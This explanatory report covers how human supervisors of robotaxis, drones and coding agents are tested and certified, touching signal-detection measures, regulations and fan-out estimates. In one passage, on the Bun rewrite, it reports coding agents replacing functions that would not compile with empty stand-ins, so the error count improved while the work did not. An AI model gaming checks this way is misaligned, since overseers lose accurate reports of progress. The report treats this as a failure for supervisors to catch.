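# Testing Whether One Person Can Safely Supervise Many AI Systems

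## What supervisors of many AI systems do, and what a certificate claims

A supervisor of many AI systems is responsible for noticing and handling failures in several of them at once. Companies that operate robotaxis, driverless trucks and delivery drones employ such supervisors. Programmers increasingly do the same work with software agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan a task and carry it out over many steps, such as editing files and running commands. An employer or regulator can test whether a supervisor is competent and issue a certificate to those who pass. What belongs in the test depends on what the supervisor does during a shift, and the shifts of a robotaxi company's remote staff and a programmer with a few dozen coding agents have little in common.

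### Robotaxis: answering requests

In February 2026 Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, according to its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026). Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* has since put the fleet at over 3,800 and repeats the figure of 70 agents. The February figures average about 43 vehicles per agent, but agents do not each watch 43 cars.

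Waymo and six other companies described the work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked them about it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that specialists at the truck company Aurora respond when a truck sends a request, and that they can advise the truck but not drive it. Waymo's letter describes a similar arrangement on a larger scale. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, and software matches it to a free agent certified for that type. The agent looks at the scene, enters an answer, and returns to a common pool to take the next request from any car. The answer may be anything from whether the cabin is clean to a path around an obstacle. The exchange takes seconds on average. The car keeps driving in the meantime, usually settles the question itself before the answer arrives, and can reject the advice.

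An agent's workload therefore depends on requests per agent rather than cars per agent. All seven companies declined to say how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Even an average would not show the busiest hours. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests that they overwhelmed the remote assistance teams, and clusters of cars sat motionless at intersections, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. The blackout was a common-cause failure, meaning one event that makes several systems fail or ask for help together.

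A remote agent can also answer a single request incorrectly. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The car had requested help, as designed, and its ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the error.

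### Software agents: reading along

Jarred Sumner had a different kind of job in May 2026. He created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and wanted to translate its half a million lines from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) recounts how he did this in 11 days with about 50 workflows, each a loop in which one agent wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak he ran four workflows at once with 16 agents each, or about 64 agents. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, and this report cites no other account of the project, so his account is useful as a description of the job but is not a neutral measure of how well he did it.

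For most of those days he read the agents' outputs, looked for problems, and had the model change the loop when he found one. About two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began issuing commands that disturbed each other's unfinished work. Later, after he asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. The stand-ins compiled, so anyone who followed only the count of remaining errors would have thought the work was progressing. At peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone can read, so much of the skill lay in choosing what to look at.

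Some errors got past Sumner, the reviewing agents and the tests. The translated program passed Bun's whole test suite on every platform before he merged it, but he later listed 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), all of which the team has fixed. One came from a check that runs in every Zig build but that Rust leaves out of the version users receive. Leaving out the check also removed a function call inside it, which in some cases broke a feature for reloading web pages during development. The feature still worked in the developers' own debug builds. This is a silent failure, an error by the AI system that triggers no alert.

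Other programmers rely on tests in the same way, and the Bun regressions show how this can go wrong. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The interviews can't establish how common this habit is, because 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers and all were regular users.

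### Two kinds of supervision

Waymo's agents do on-request supervision, in which the system requests help from the person. Sumner mostly did continuous monitoring, in which the person must notice problems unprompted. A test that suits one kind of supervision can fail to measure what matters in the other.

Somebody who answers requests has to make sense of a street they were not looking at a moment ago, apply the right rule, answer quickly, and drop the matter when the next request comes. If requests pile up, they (or the software that assigns the work) must also decide which can wait. They cannot catch a failure that the car has not recognised, because nothing prompts them to look. Somebody who monitors continuously must decide for themselves when to look, so they need a good idea of what normal work looks like, a sense of where each system has got to, and the stamina to keep checking when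 the last hundred checks found nothing. It seems quite possible to be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other, so a certificate earned by answering requests is weak evidence that its holder can monitor well.

Job descriptions do not always make clear which kind of supervision an employer expects. Zoox, another robotaxi company, writes in its letter that its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but that team members are not involved until a car sends a request. Tesla's operators "monitor" the queue of requests. Unlike Waymo's agents, they may also drive a car directly, at up to 10 miles per hour, as a last resort. Before writing the test, a certifier would have to find out whether a Zoox employee has failed at the job by overlooking a misbehaving car that never sent a request.

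### Why supervising differs from doing

Being able to do a job, such as driving, helps a person supervise AI systems that do it, but testing that skill is not enough to certify a supervisor, because three well-known effects of automation can keep people from using it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews these effects as part of an argument that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities it requires. It is a position paper that draws on other researchers' studies and does not itself measure anyone's performance. The experiments on missed failures are covered later, with the design of test scenarios.

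Supervisors pay less attention when little goes wrong, which researchers call complacency. It is worst in continuous monitoring, because a supervisor whose systems almost never fail rarely finds a problem by looking. People also accept suggestions from automation that is usually right even when those suggestions are wrong, which is called automation bias. This also affects supervisors who step in only on request. According to Motional's letter, a car that asks for help also sends a proposed plan, which the human agent may approve or replace. An agent who has approved many sensible plans in a row may well stop examining them. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for the same problem among users of software agents, who face one approval prompt after another.

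Unused skills also decay. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. A test at the end of training measures people while their manual skills are fresh, but the certificate has to cover the months that follow.

### The claim behind a certificate

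Whoever issues a certificate is claiming, roughly, that a particular person, supervising a set number of particular systems under specified conditions, will catch and handle specified failures in time. Each part of that claim limits what a pass shows. A person who can handle four workflows has not shown that they can handle forty. "In time" may mean seconds for a car stopped in a traffic lane, and for Sumner's agents it could mean any time before the code reached users. The list of failures can also go out of date while the certificate is still in force. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now.

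Waymo's letter gives enough detail to compare a real certificate with this sentence. Agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle live ones, the software gives them only the tools they are certified to use, and they recertify every six months. On the job, Waymo measures whether their answers are correct and how long they take. If the tests measure the same things, a pass supports the claim that the agent can answer that type of request correctly and promptly. That claim is useful and fits the job as Waymo describes it. A pass would not by itself show that the agent can keep up when a blackout fills the queue, and it would be almost no evidence that the agent could spot a car that is in trouble but has not requested help.

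### Validity and reliability

Validity is how far evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test score. It depends on the conclusion as well as the test, so the same score can be valid evidence that someone can answer a blocked-lane request but poor evidence that they can supervise a fleet. Reliability is how far the same person would get the same result on another form of the test.

A test can be reliable and still invalid for its purpose. Suppose a candidate takes a 50-question quiz on the operations manual and scores 46, then scores 47 on another version a week later. If other candidates' scores are just as steady, the quiz is highly reliable. One question asks what a car must do when a school bus extends its stop sign, and everybody gets it right. But none of them had to find the stop sign in a camera image, with other requests waiting, after an hour in which nothing happened. If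 the certificate is supposed to show that its holder will notice failures, the quiz offers almost no evidence of that. Adding a hundred similar questions would make the scores steadier but wouldn't make them better evidence.

An unreliable test can't support firm conclusions about a candidate. If someone passes on Monday but would have failed on Tuesday because the scenarios were different, the result depends partly on luck.

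### Measuring whether someone notices errors

A test of whether a supervisor notices errors needs both cases that contain an error and cases that do not. The hit rate is the share of real errors that the supervisor catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct cases that the supervisor flags. Ordinary work rarely yields a trustworthy hit rate. Sumner can count the regressions that people found after the merge, but he can't calculate what share he and his reviewing agents caught, because nobody knows how many remain. Test designers get around this by planting known errors, called seeded errors, among normal cases.

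Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a test has 100 cases, of which 20 contain a seeded error and 80 are correct. A supervisor flags 16 of the 20 errors and 8 of the 80 correct cases. The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. To combine them into one measure of how well the supervisor tells errors from correct cases, psychologists use d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

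The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, which has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point with the fraction p of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50%) is 0. Proportions above a half give positive values, and those below a half give negative ones. For the supervisor in the example, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28, so

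d′ ≈ 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

The formula assumes that each case arouses some degree of suspicion in the supervisor, who flags those above a personal threshold. If suspicion follows one bell curve for correct cases and another of equal width for errors, d′ is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. The curves overlap only moderately at a d′ of 2.12 and coincide at 0, where the supervisor cannot tell errors from correct cases.

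A supervisor who flags all 100 cases catches all 20 errors but also flags all 80 correct cases, and could have done so without looking at any of them. A certifier who considered only the hit rate would rank this supervisor above the person who caught 16 errors. The d′ formula needs a small adjustment at exactly 100%, where z is infinite, but someone who flags 99% of the errors and 99% of the correct cases has a d′ of 2.33 − 2.33 = 0. Someone who tosses a coin for each case can expect to flag half the errors and half the correct cases, which also gives a d′ of 0.

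Two people can also have the same d′ and behave quite differently. A supervisor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84, which is the same 2.12 as before. On the 100-case test, this person catches two more errors and raises eight more false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how much harm is done by missing an error and by stopping a car or an agent that was doing nothing wrong, and d′ measures neither.

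## What existing rules and licences test

Regulators in several industries decide who may supervise automated machines, but they require very different proof of competence. The operator of a US nuclear reactor must handle simulated accidents in front of a government examiner to get a licence, and must pass a similar test every year to keep it. For drones, robotaxis, remotely operated ships and most other AI systems, the rules mostly require training, qualifications or hours of experience, and the employer decides whether the person can do the job.

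| Regime | Who must be competent | Who tests them | Simulator or impaired conditions | Number of systems per person | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones: proposed US Part 108 | Flight coordinators and an operations supervisor | The employer; no government exam | No such test for individuals | No general figure; the manufacturer's manual gives a ratio | No retest, but coordinators need five hours' experience every 12 months |
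| Robotaxis: Germany, UK, California, China | Remote staff, or in the UK the operating company | Mostly the employer | No common requirement | China only: at most three vehicles | No common requirement |
| Ships: IMO code, UK industry code, DNV scheme | Masters and operators working ashore | The employer or national authority; DNV offers outside certification | Possible under DNV's voluntary scheme | No general figure | Varies by country and scheme |
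| Reactors: US Part 55 | Every licensed operator | The regulator at first, then the plant under an approved programme | Both | Minimum crew for a given number of reactors | Operating test every year, written exam at least every two years |
| AI generally: EU AI Act | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Left open | Left open | None | None |

### Drones: five hours and the employer's judgement

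Part 108 would let US companies routinely fly drones beyond the sight of anyone on the ground, which they can now do only under individual waivers and exemptions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2025) published the proposal in August 2025 and received more than a million comments. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and is due by 7 December, so the details could change. When the FAA reopened the comment period in January, it asked for more comments on right-of-way and on how aircraft broadcast their position, but not on training.

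The proposal creates two jobs with confusing titles. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"), flight coordinators oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary. The operations supervisor is closer to a manager, responsible for the safety of the whole operation, including whether everyone has the right training. Neither would need a pilot's certificate from the FAA.

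The company would judge whether its operations supervisor and flight coordinators are qualified. An operations supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise. A flight coordinator would need at least five hours of experience operating the same make and model of aircraft in the previous 12 months, supervised by another coordinator, the operations supervisor or someone else the company designates. DroneXL (2025), a trade publication that quotes the proposal's explanatory text at length, reports that the FAA calls this approach a "corporate responsibility model".

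The FAA reasons that the aircraft will do most of what a pilot used to do. Coordinators could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to give simple commands, such as a change of height or heading, but would not have a joystick. Individuals who fly small drones under the existing Part 107 rules must pass a knowledge test. The FAA justifies the difference partly by saying that many of them are hobbyists who might not otherwise learn the regulations. A Part 108 company would have to train its own staff.

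Testing coordinators on how well they fly by hand makes little sense, since the equipment would not let them do it, but there is still reason to test them on other skills. They have to notice when a drone is behaving oddly, decide whether to step in, and choose which aircraft to deal with first if several are in trouble. Automation handles the routine work and leaves the person with the unusual cases, which may not come up in five quiet hours.

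The experience requirement also seems not to depend on how many drones the coordinator will supervise. It specifies a make and model, so five hours with one aircraft would apparently satisfy it even for someone who will supervise twenty. Other provisions do address the number of aircraft. Manufacturers would state the ratio of aircraft to coordinators in their manuals, according to Pilot Institute, a training company. The FAA would also consider, case by case, proposals to fly several drones, and Autonomy Global (2025) lists a further duty not to give coordinators more aircraft than they can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions".

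That last duty is close to what a certificate ought to show. But none of these accounts describes a test in which a particular coordinator must manage that many aircraft during an emergency. The manufacturer's figure may rest on good trials, but the manufacturer has a commercial reason to want it high, because a drone that needs less of a coordinator's attention is cheaper to run.

The FAA's scrutiny would depend on the size and risk of the operation. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that a company could deliver packages with up to 100 active drones on a permit, the lighter of two forms of approval. The limits would be 25 for aerial surveying and 10 for farming. These limits apply to the company's fleet, not to one person's workload. Larger fleets, heavier drones and flights over denser areas would need an operating certificate, which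 would require the company to run a training programme that the FAA accepts and undergo validation testing. The FAA would then have evidence about the operation as a whole beyond the employer's own statements, but it would still not examine individual coordinators.

The strongest objections to this arrangement come from the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 39 unions whose members include airline pilots and air traffic controllers. Its letter to the agency, *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), argues that five hours is too little when other commercial operators require at least 25 hours of paid flights with a check pilot. The federation also objects that coordinators could earn all five hours in training flights, which never fully reproduce real ones. It wants something like an airline's line check, in which an examiner observes a crew at work on an ordinary flight.

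The unions have a stake in this, since many of their members hold the licences that drone companies could do without. Their figure of 25 hours comes from a different job, and they give no evidence in their letter that a coordinator becomes competent at 25 hours rather than five or fifty. The line check is the better suggestion because somebody would watch the coordinator work. It would still need additions, since most ordinary flights involve no emergency.

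### Robotaxis: credentials, training and one fixed ratio

Germany has the most detailed rules on who may supervise a driverless car. Its Road Traffic Act requires each of these cars to have a technical supervisor, who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor must act when the car signals a problem, so this is on-request supervision. A 2022 ordinance requires technical supervisors to have a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, hold a driving licence and complete training from the manufacturer.

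The job is to look at an unfamiliar street, judge the car's plan and reply quickly. An engineering degree is weak evidence that someone can do that, although an engineer may well understand better than most people why a sensor has failed. The manufacturer's course is more relevant because it covers the actual vehicle. It is better evidence if trainees have to reject bad plans during the course than if they only hear about them.

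Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed company will be responsible for vehicles that travel with nobody in charge on board. The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, ministers could use those regulations to require a performance test for remote staff, or could accept a description of the company's training.

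Before a rewrite that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles began in 2025, California's rules for testing driverless cars required manufacturers to run a training programme for their remote operators, but left them to certify that each operator had completed enough training to do the job safely. Each operator also needed the right class of driving licence, which shows that the holder could once drive a car from the driver's seat. Waymo's agents advise cars but do not steer them, so the licence covers little of their job beyond knowledge of the road rules. It is more relevant to Tesla's operators, who can drive a car remotely as a last resort, but the driving test does not assess driving with a delayed video feed.

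China is the only one of the four to set a minimum ratio of supervisors to vehicles. Its Ministry of Transport issued safety guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety officers in designated areas, if the city government consents. The guidelines require at least one officer for every three vehicles, and officers must be trained and able to handle emergencies.

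Waymo had about 43 cars for each agent on duty in February 2026, so the Chinese limit would require roughly 14 times as many people for the same fleet. The comparison counts less against Waymo because its agents answer occasional questions, whereas the Chinese officers must be ready to take over a car. An inspector can check a fixed ratio by counting, and the ratio guarantees some spare capacity when many cars request help at once. But it doesn't show that a given officer can handle three cars, and it treats three cars on empty suburban roads the same as three in a city centre during a storm.

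### Ships: standards written for people on board

The main international treaty on seafarers' competence, STCW, applies to people serving aboard seagoing ships, so it does not cover someone who controls a ship from an office on land, however similar the work. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, has been writing a code for autonomous ships to deal with this and other gaps. Under its timetable, member states were due to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, and a compulsory version was to take effect in 2032. Drafts keep a human master responsible for every ship but allow that master to be ashore.

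Industry bodies describe in more detail what the person must be able to do. Maritime UK, which represents the British shipping industry, publishes a code of practice with tables of the knowledge and skills that operators need for different kinds of vessel. An employer could turn such a table into a test fairly easily, since each entry names something to examine. The code is voluntary, however, and a company that marks every entry as met after a classroom course has much weaker evidence of its operators' skill than one that watches them recover from a lost video link.

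DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships, has written a competence standard for operators in remote control centres and a scheme for certifying them. Under the scheme, someone other than the employer assesses the operator, and the assessment can include simulator exercises. Of the robotaxi, drone and shipping rules, this scheme comes closest to an independent test of performance. But shipowners have to use it only if a national authority or a customer requires it.

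### Reactors: a test with failures in it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators individually under Part 55 of its regulations. Unlike a person supervising many AI systems, a reactor crew typically looks after one or two reactors, whose designs change slowly, and works from a control room with thousands of indicators and alarms. The work is still a useful comparison because automatic systems handle much of it, and the dangerous failures are so rare that an operator could go a whole career without meeting most of them.

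Candidates sit a written exam and then an operating test, which takes place partly in a simulator and partly on a walk through the plant. They have to read instruments, recognise alarms and take the right action in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The plant may write the exam for the NRC's approval, but NRC examiners conduct the operating test. Under their standards, the simulator scenarios combine failed instruments, failed equipment and at least one major upset to the plant. These are degraded-condition scenarios, exercises in which information, communications or equipment is impaired, and an examiner grades each candidate's actions.

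The licence lasts six years and is valid only for the facility named on it. Operators follow a requalification programme that repeats at least every two years, with a written exam in each cycle and an operating test every year. Part 55 also lists events that they must practise. They must practise some every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They must practise others every two years, including failed nuclear instruments and the "malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity", in which the automation pushes the reactor's power the wrong way. An equivalent list for a robotaxi agent might include a citywide blackout, a frozen camera image and a car whose proposed path is wrong.

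The plant runs these later tests. The NRC approves the programme and normally accepts the plant's statement that an operator has passed, but it can give its own exam instead. So even the strictest of the five regimes leaves most testing to the employer. It differs from the other four because the employer has to conduct a defined kind of test on a fixed schedule, and a regulator can check the result.

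Part 55 separately requires recent practice. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague's direction before working alone again.

The NRC's quarterly minimum comes to at least 224 hours a year, compared with five for a drone coordinator under the proposed Part 108. Under STCW, ships' officers can renew a certificate in several ways, including by showing 12 months of sea service in the past five years or three months in the past six months. A small delivery drone can do far less damage than a reactor, so the figures need not match. But all three rules count time on duty, which is an indirect measure of practice. Somebody can spend 224 hours watching a machine work perfectly and get no practice at handling its failures.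 The NRC requires the annual test as well as the shifts, while Part 108 would require only the hours.

A different NRC regulation sets the minimum number of licensed operators according to how many reactors are running and how many control rooms they share. Like China's ratio, this minimum is easy to inspect. Unlike remote safety officers in China, reactor operators must also pass a government test.

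Part 53, a separate set of NRC rules for newer reactor designs, relaxes some of this. Under the version the NRC proposed in October 2024, a plant could replace the fixed minimum crew with its own staffing plan, backed by an analysis of the work its operators do. A plant that could show its safety does not depend on human action could use a new class of operator, whom it would train and examine itself, without an individual NRC licensing exam.

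This resembles the FAA's argument for Part 108 that the less a machine depends on a person, the less the government needs to test that person. I find the reactor version more convincing because it first requires showing that the plant's safety does not depend on the operator. The FAA's own description of the coordinator's job includes stepping in to keep flights safe, so safety sometimes depends on the coordinator.

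### The EU AI Act: competence without a test

The European Union's AI Act applies across industries. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

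Neither article specifies how to show competence. An employer could measure what share of planted errors each overseer catches, or could file a certificate from a two-hour online course. The first would be much better evidence that the person can spot anomalies, but the Act does not require it. The Act also sets no limit on the number of systems per person and no date for a retest. Employers still have a reason to take the duty seriously, because fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

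These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, Articles 14 and 26 will not cover many of the people who supervise several systems at once. The Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars, aircraft and marine equipment to the separate laws on those products, so the articles will not directly govern a robotaxi company's remote staff. They also will not cover a programmer who supervises 64 coding agents, unless the agents count as a high-risk system. The supervisors they most clearly cover are in office jobs, such as a recruiter who checks the rankings of several automated screening tools.

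### Who should run the test

An employer is in many ways the best organisation to write the test. It knows which failures its systems produce and what its screens look like, and it can change the test when either changes. The obstacles that caused most of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 are now a minor cause, so a government exam written that year would have been mostly about a problem that has nearly gone. Waymo's six-monthly tests are already more specific and more frequent than anything in the four sets of robotaxi rules above.

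The employer also decides how many systems each person supervises, how long shifts last and whether anyone can help when requests pile up, all of which affect whether the job can be done. A personal licence could shift blame for those decisions onto a worker who had no say in them. Under the FAA's model, the company is responsible and can lose its permission to fly.

A regulator might also impose a bad test. There is no widely accepted exam for supervising forty robotaxis, and a regulator in a hurry might settle for a multiple-choice quiz on the rules. Companies would then train people to pass the quiz, and the certificate would look more official but be no better evidence that its holder can supervise the vehicles safely.

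Leaving everything to the employer creates a conflict of interest, because the employer has to pay to retrain or replace each candidate who fails, and saves money whenever one person can take on more systems. This can affect the result even if everyone is honest. A manager with shifts to fill will find reasons to think that a borderline score is good enough, or that a difficult scenario was unrealistic.

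If each company writes its own test and publishes nothing, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a 95% pass rate reflects excellent training or easy questions. Companies that would not tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff intervene seem unlikely to volunteer how often those staff give wrong answers. A single company may also have seen very few of the rarest failures. Waymo learned from the San Francisco blackout what happens when a whole fleet requests help at once, and a regulator could make all the other companies rehearse the same event before it happens to them.

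On balance, there is a strong case for letting employers write and run the test, but little case for letting them be the only ones who see it. The reactor rules allow the first without the second. The FAA could do the same for drones under the certificate route in Part 108, where it already has to accept the company's training programme. It could refuse any programme in which coordinators never face several failures at once while supervising as many aircraft as they will on the job, and it could send an inspector to watch some of the tests.

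The permit route has no equivalent step. Cost matters more there, because a farm business with ten drones can't afford a full copy of the control room, as a reactor operator's employer can. An annual exam on the nuclear model would also be out of proportion to the harm the farm's drones could do over an empty field. But a delivery company could fly 100 drones over a suburb under the same kind of permit, and it is much harder to see why its coordinators should need only five hours and their employer's approval.

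## Deciding how many systems and which failures the certificate covers

Before anyone writes a scenario, the certifier has to decide what the test should cover and record those decisions in a test specification. The specification lists the supervisor's tasks, the failures they must catch, the time allowed for each, the number and mix of systems, the interface, and the software version. The certifier can get most of these from a study of the job. The number of systems is harder to set, because it depends on all the other entries and simple methods overestimate it.

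### Writing the specification

In personnel psychology, a job analysis is a study of what a job requires. For the job of supervising AI systems, it means watching experienced people on quiet and busy shifts, reading the logs, and asking what went wrong in the past year.

The task list can start from the four steps in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003). A person supervising several robots chooses which one to help, works out what is happening to it, plans what it should do, and turns the plan into commands. Software sometimes takes over a step, as at Waymo, where it assigns each request to an agent. A supervisor who monitors continuously has an extra first step, noticing that something is wrong.

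Olsen and Goodrich thought that working out what is happening was probably the biggest limit on how many robots a person can handle. They warned that this may take longer when software picks the robot, because the person doesn't know why the software picked it. A test that shows candidates one situation at a time, with a paragraph of explanation, would leave out much of the difficulty.

Company logs supply most of the list of failures, but they contain only what a system reported or a person noticed, so the certifier also has to ask engineers which errors trigger no alert and look at complaints from the public and accidents at other companies. The regressions in Bun passed every automated test, so a list drawn from failed tests would have omitted them.

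Each failure needs a time limit, which should be worked out backwards from the harm rather than based on the average speed of current staff. Suppose, as an illustration, that a stopped car begins to hold up a fire engine after 60 seconds and takes 15 seconds to move once it has an answer, which leaves 45 seconds. If the request spends 30 of those seconds in a queue, the agent has 15 seconds to understand the scene and reply. The specification should give the queue time and the reply time separately, because the agent controls only the reply, while the employer controls the queue.

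Part of a specification for a robotaxi agent might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Failure | How the agent finds out | Time allowed | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops at a dark traffic signal | Request | 30 seconds | Confirm once the junction is clear |
| Car proposes to pass a school bus with its stop sign out | Request with a plausible plan | 30 seconds | Reject the plan |
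| Camera image freezes while the agent is answering | No alert | 10 seconds | Stop advising from that image and switch cameras |
| Passenger leaves a door open | Request | 3 minutes | Contact the passenger or send someone |
| Power cut makes many cars ask at once | Growing queue | 2 minutes to report it | Call for help and answer urgent requests first |

The frozen image is a silent failure that an agent who otherwise supervises only on request may miss. It would be easy to leave off the list because the car did ask for help, but with a different problem.

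The mix of systems matters as well as the number. Olsen and Goodrich point out that someone who switches between different kinds of robot has to adjust to each one's abilities as well as its situation. A test with 20 identical drones is therefore weak evidence about a shift with 10 drones of one model and 10 of another. The specification includes the interface because it affects how quickly a person can see what is wrong, and the software version because an update can change how often a system needs help and which errors it makes.

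### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many systems one person can serve. Olsen and Goodrich base it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because nobody can see exactly when a person is thinking about a robot, but later researchers measure it in minutes.) One robot takes up this share of a person's time:

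interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is 1 divided by that share, which simplifies to

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a hypothetical drone can fly unattended for 19 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, its fan-out is 19 ÷ 1 + 1 = 20. In each 20-minute cycle, 20 of these drones need a total of 20 minutes of attention, so the supervisor has just enough time.

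But that supervisor is busy every second, with the drones needing attention in perfect rotation, and nobody works like that for a whole shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed markedly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. With a 70% limit, the same supervisor could handle 14 drones (UAVs).

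The two times also vary more than the formula suggests. A company can lengthen neglect time just by slowing its robots, and a supervisor who distrusts a robot shortens it by stepping in sooner. Interaction time tends to rise as robots are added, because the supervisor has more of them to choose from and remember. If a certifier measures both times with five drones and applies the formula to a fleet of 20, the result will probably overstate how many drones one person can supervise.

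Olsen and Goodrich describe a more direct method, in which robots are added until the team's performance stops improving. It takes many trials but gives a realistic answer. A certifier could do this with a few experienced supervisors before fixing the number in the specification. The certifier would have to check that performance levelled off because the supervisor was overloaded, rather than because there was too little work for all the robots or they got in each other's way.

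### What waiting does to the estimate

The original formula takes no account of the time a system spends in trouble before anyone attends to it. Cummings and Mitchell add that waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 1 minute on average, the estimate falls from 20 drones to 19 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 10.5.

The estimate falls so steeply because the corrected formula counts time a drone spends waiting in trouble the same as time the supervisor spends working. A drone waiting in a queue doesn't take up the supervisor's attention, so the supervisor would not run out of time at 10.5 drones. Counting waiting time this way is reasonable if a waiting drone might crash, but too harsh if it can safely hover. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person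 could control.

They count the time a vehicle waits because the supervisor is busy with another one, and the time it waits because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs attention. To measure both, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a military mission. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The people were split into four groups of three, and each group used a different version of the planning display. The simplest version was a table of times. The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

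Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits cut the estimated capacity by an amount that depended on the display, from 36% with the most automated version to 67%. The people who did worst had a display that highlighted future busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. They spent so long perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

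Three people per display is too few to say how much each design helps or harms, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising. Nobody in the experiment supervised more than four drones, so the capacity figures are calculated from the formula rather than observed. The finding about unnoticed problems is still useful to a certifier. In on-request supervision, the system announces its own problem, which should remove much of the time a problem waits to be noticed. A number that is safe for someone who answers requests may therefore be far too high for someone who has to notice problems unprompted, even with the same vehicles.

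### Why an average is not enough

Suppose one agent serves 40 robotaxis, each car needs help once every two hours, and each request takes 1.5 minutes to handle. The agent gets 20 requests an hour and spends 30 minutes on them. Being busy half the time seems manageable.

Requests do not arrive at even intervals, however. If they arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the agent starts on a request:

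average wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

| Cars | Requests per hour | Busy share | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 56 | 28 | 70% | 3.5 minutes |
| 72 | 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |

Going from 40 cars to 72 makes the average wait nine times as long. Even with 40 cars, more than a third of requests would wait over a minute, according to the same model. If the specification allows 45 seconds for a car blocking a fire engine, one agent who is busy half the time will often miss the limit through no fault of their own. The employer would need to put urgent requests at the front of the queue or have agents share the work.

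Requests wait less when agents share a pool of cars. NASA and other researchers write this arrangement as m:N, meaning that m people together supervise N vehicles. Two agents who share 80 cars are each as busy as one agent with 40, but under the same assumptions the average wait falls from 90 seconds to 30, because a request waits only when both agents are occupied.

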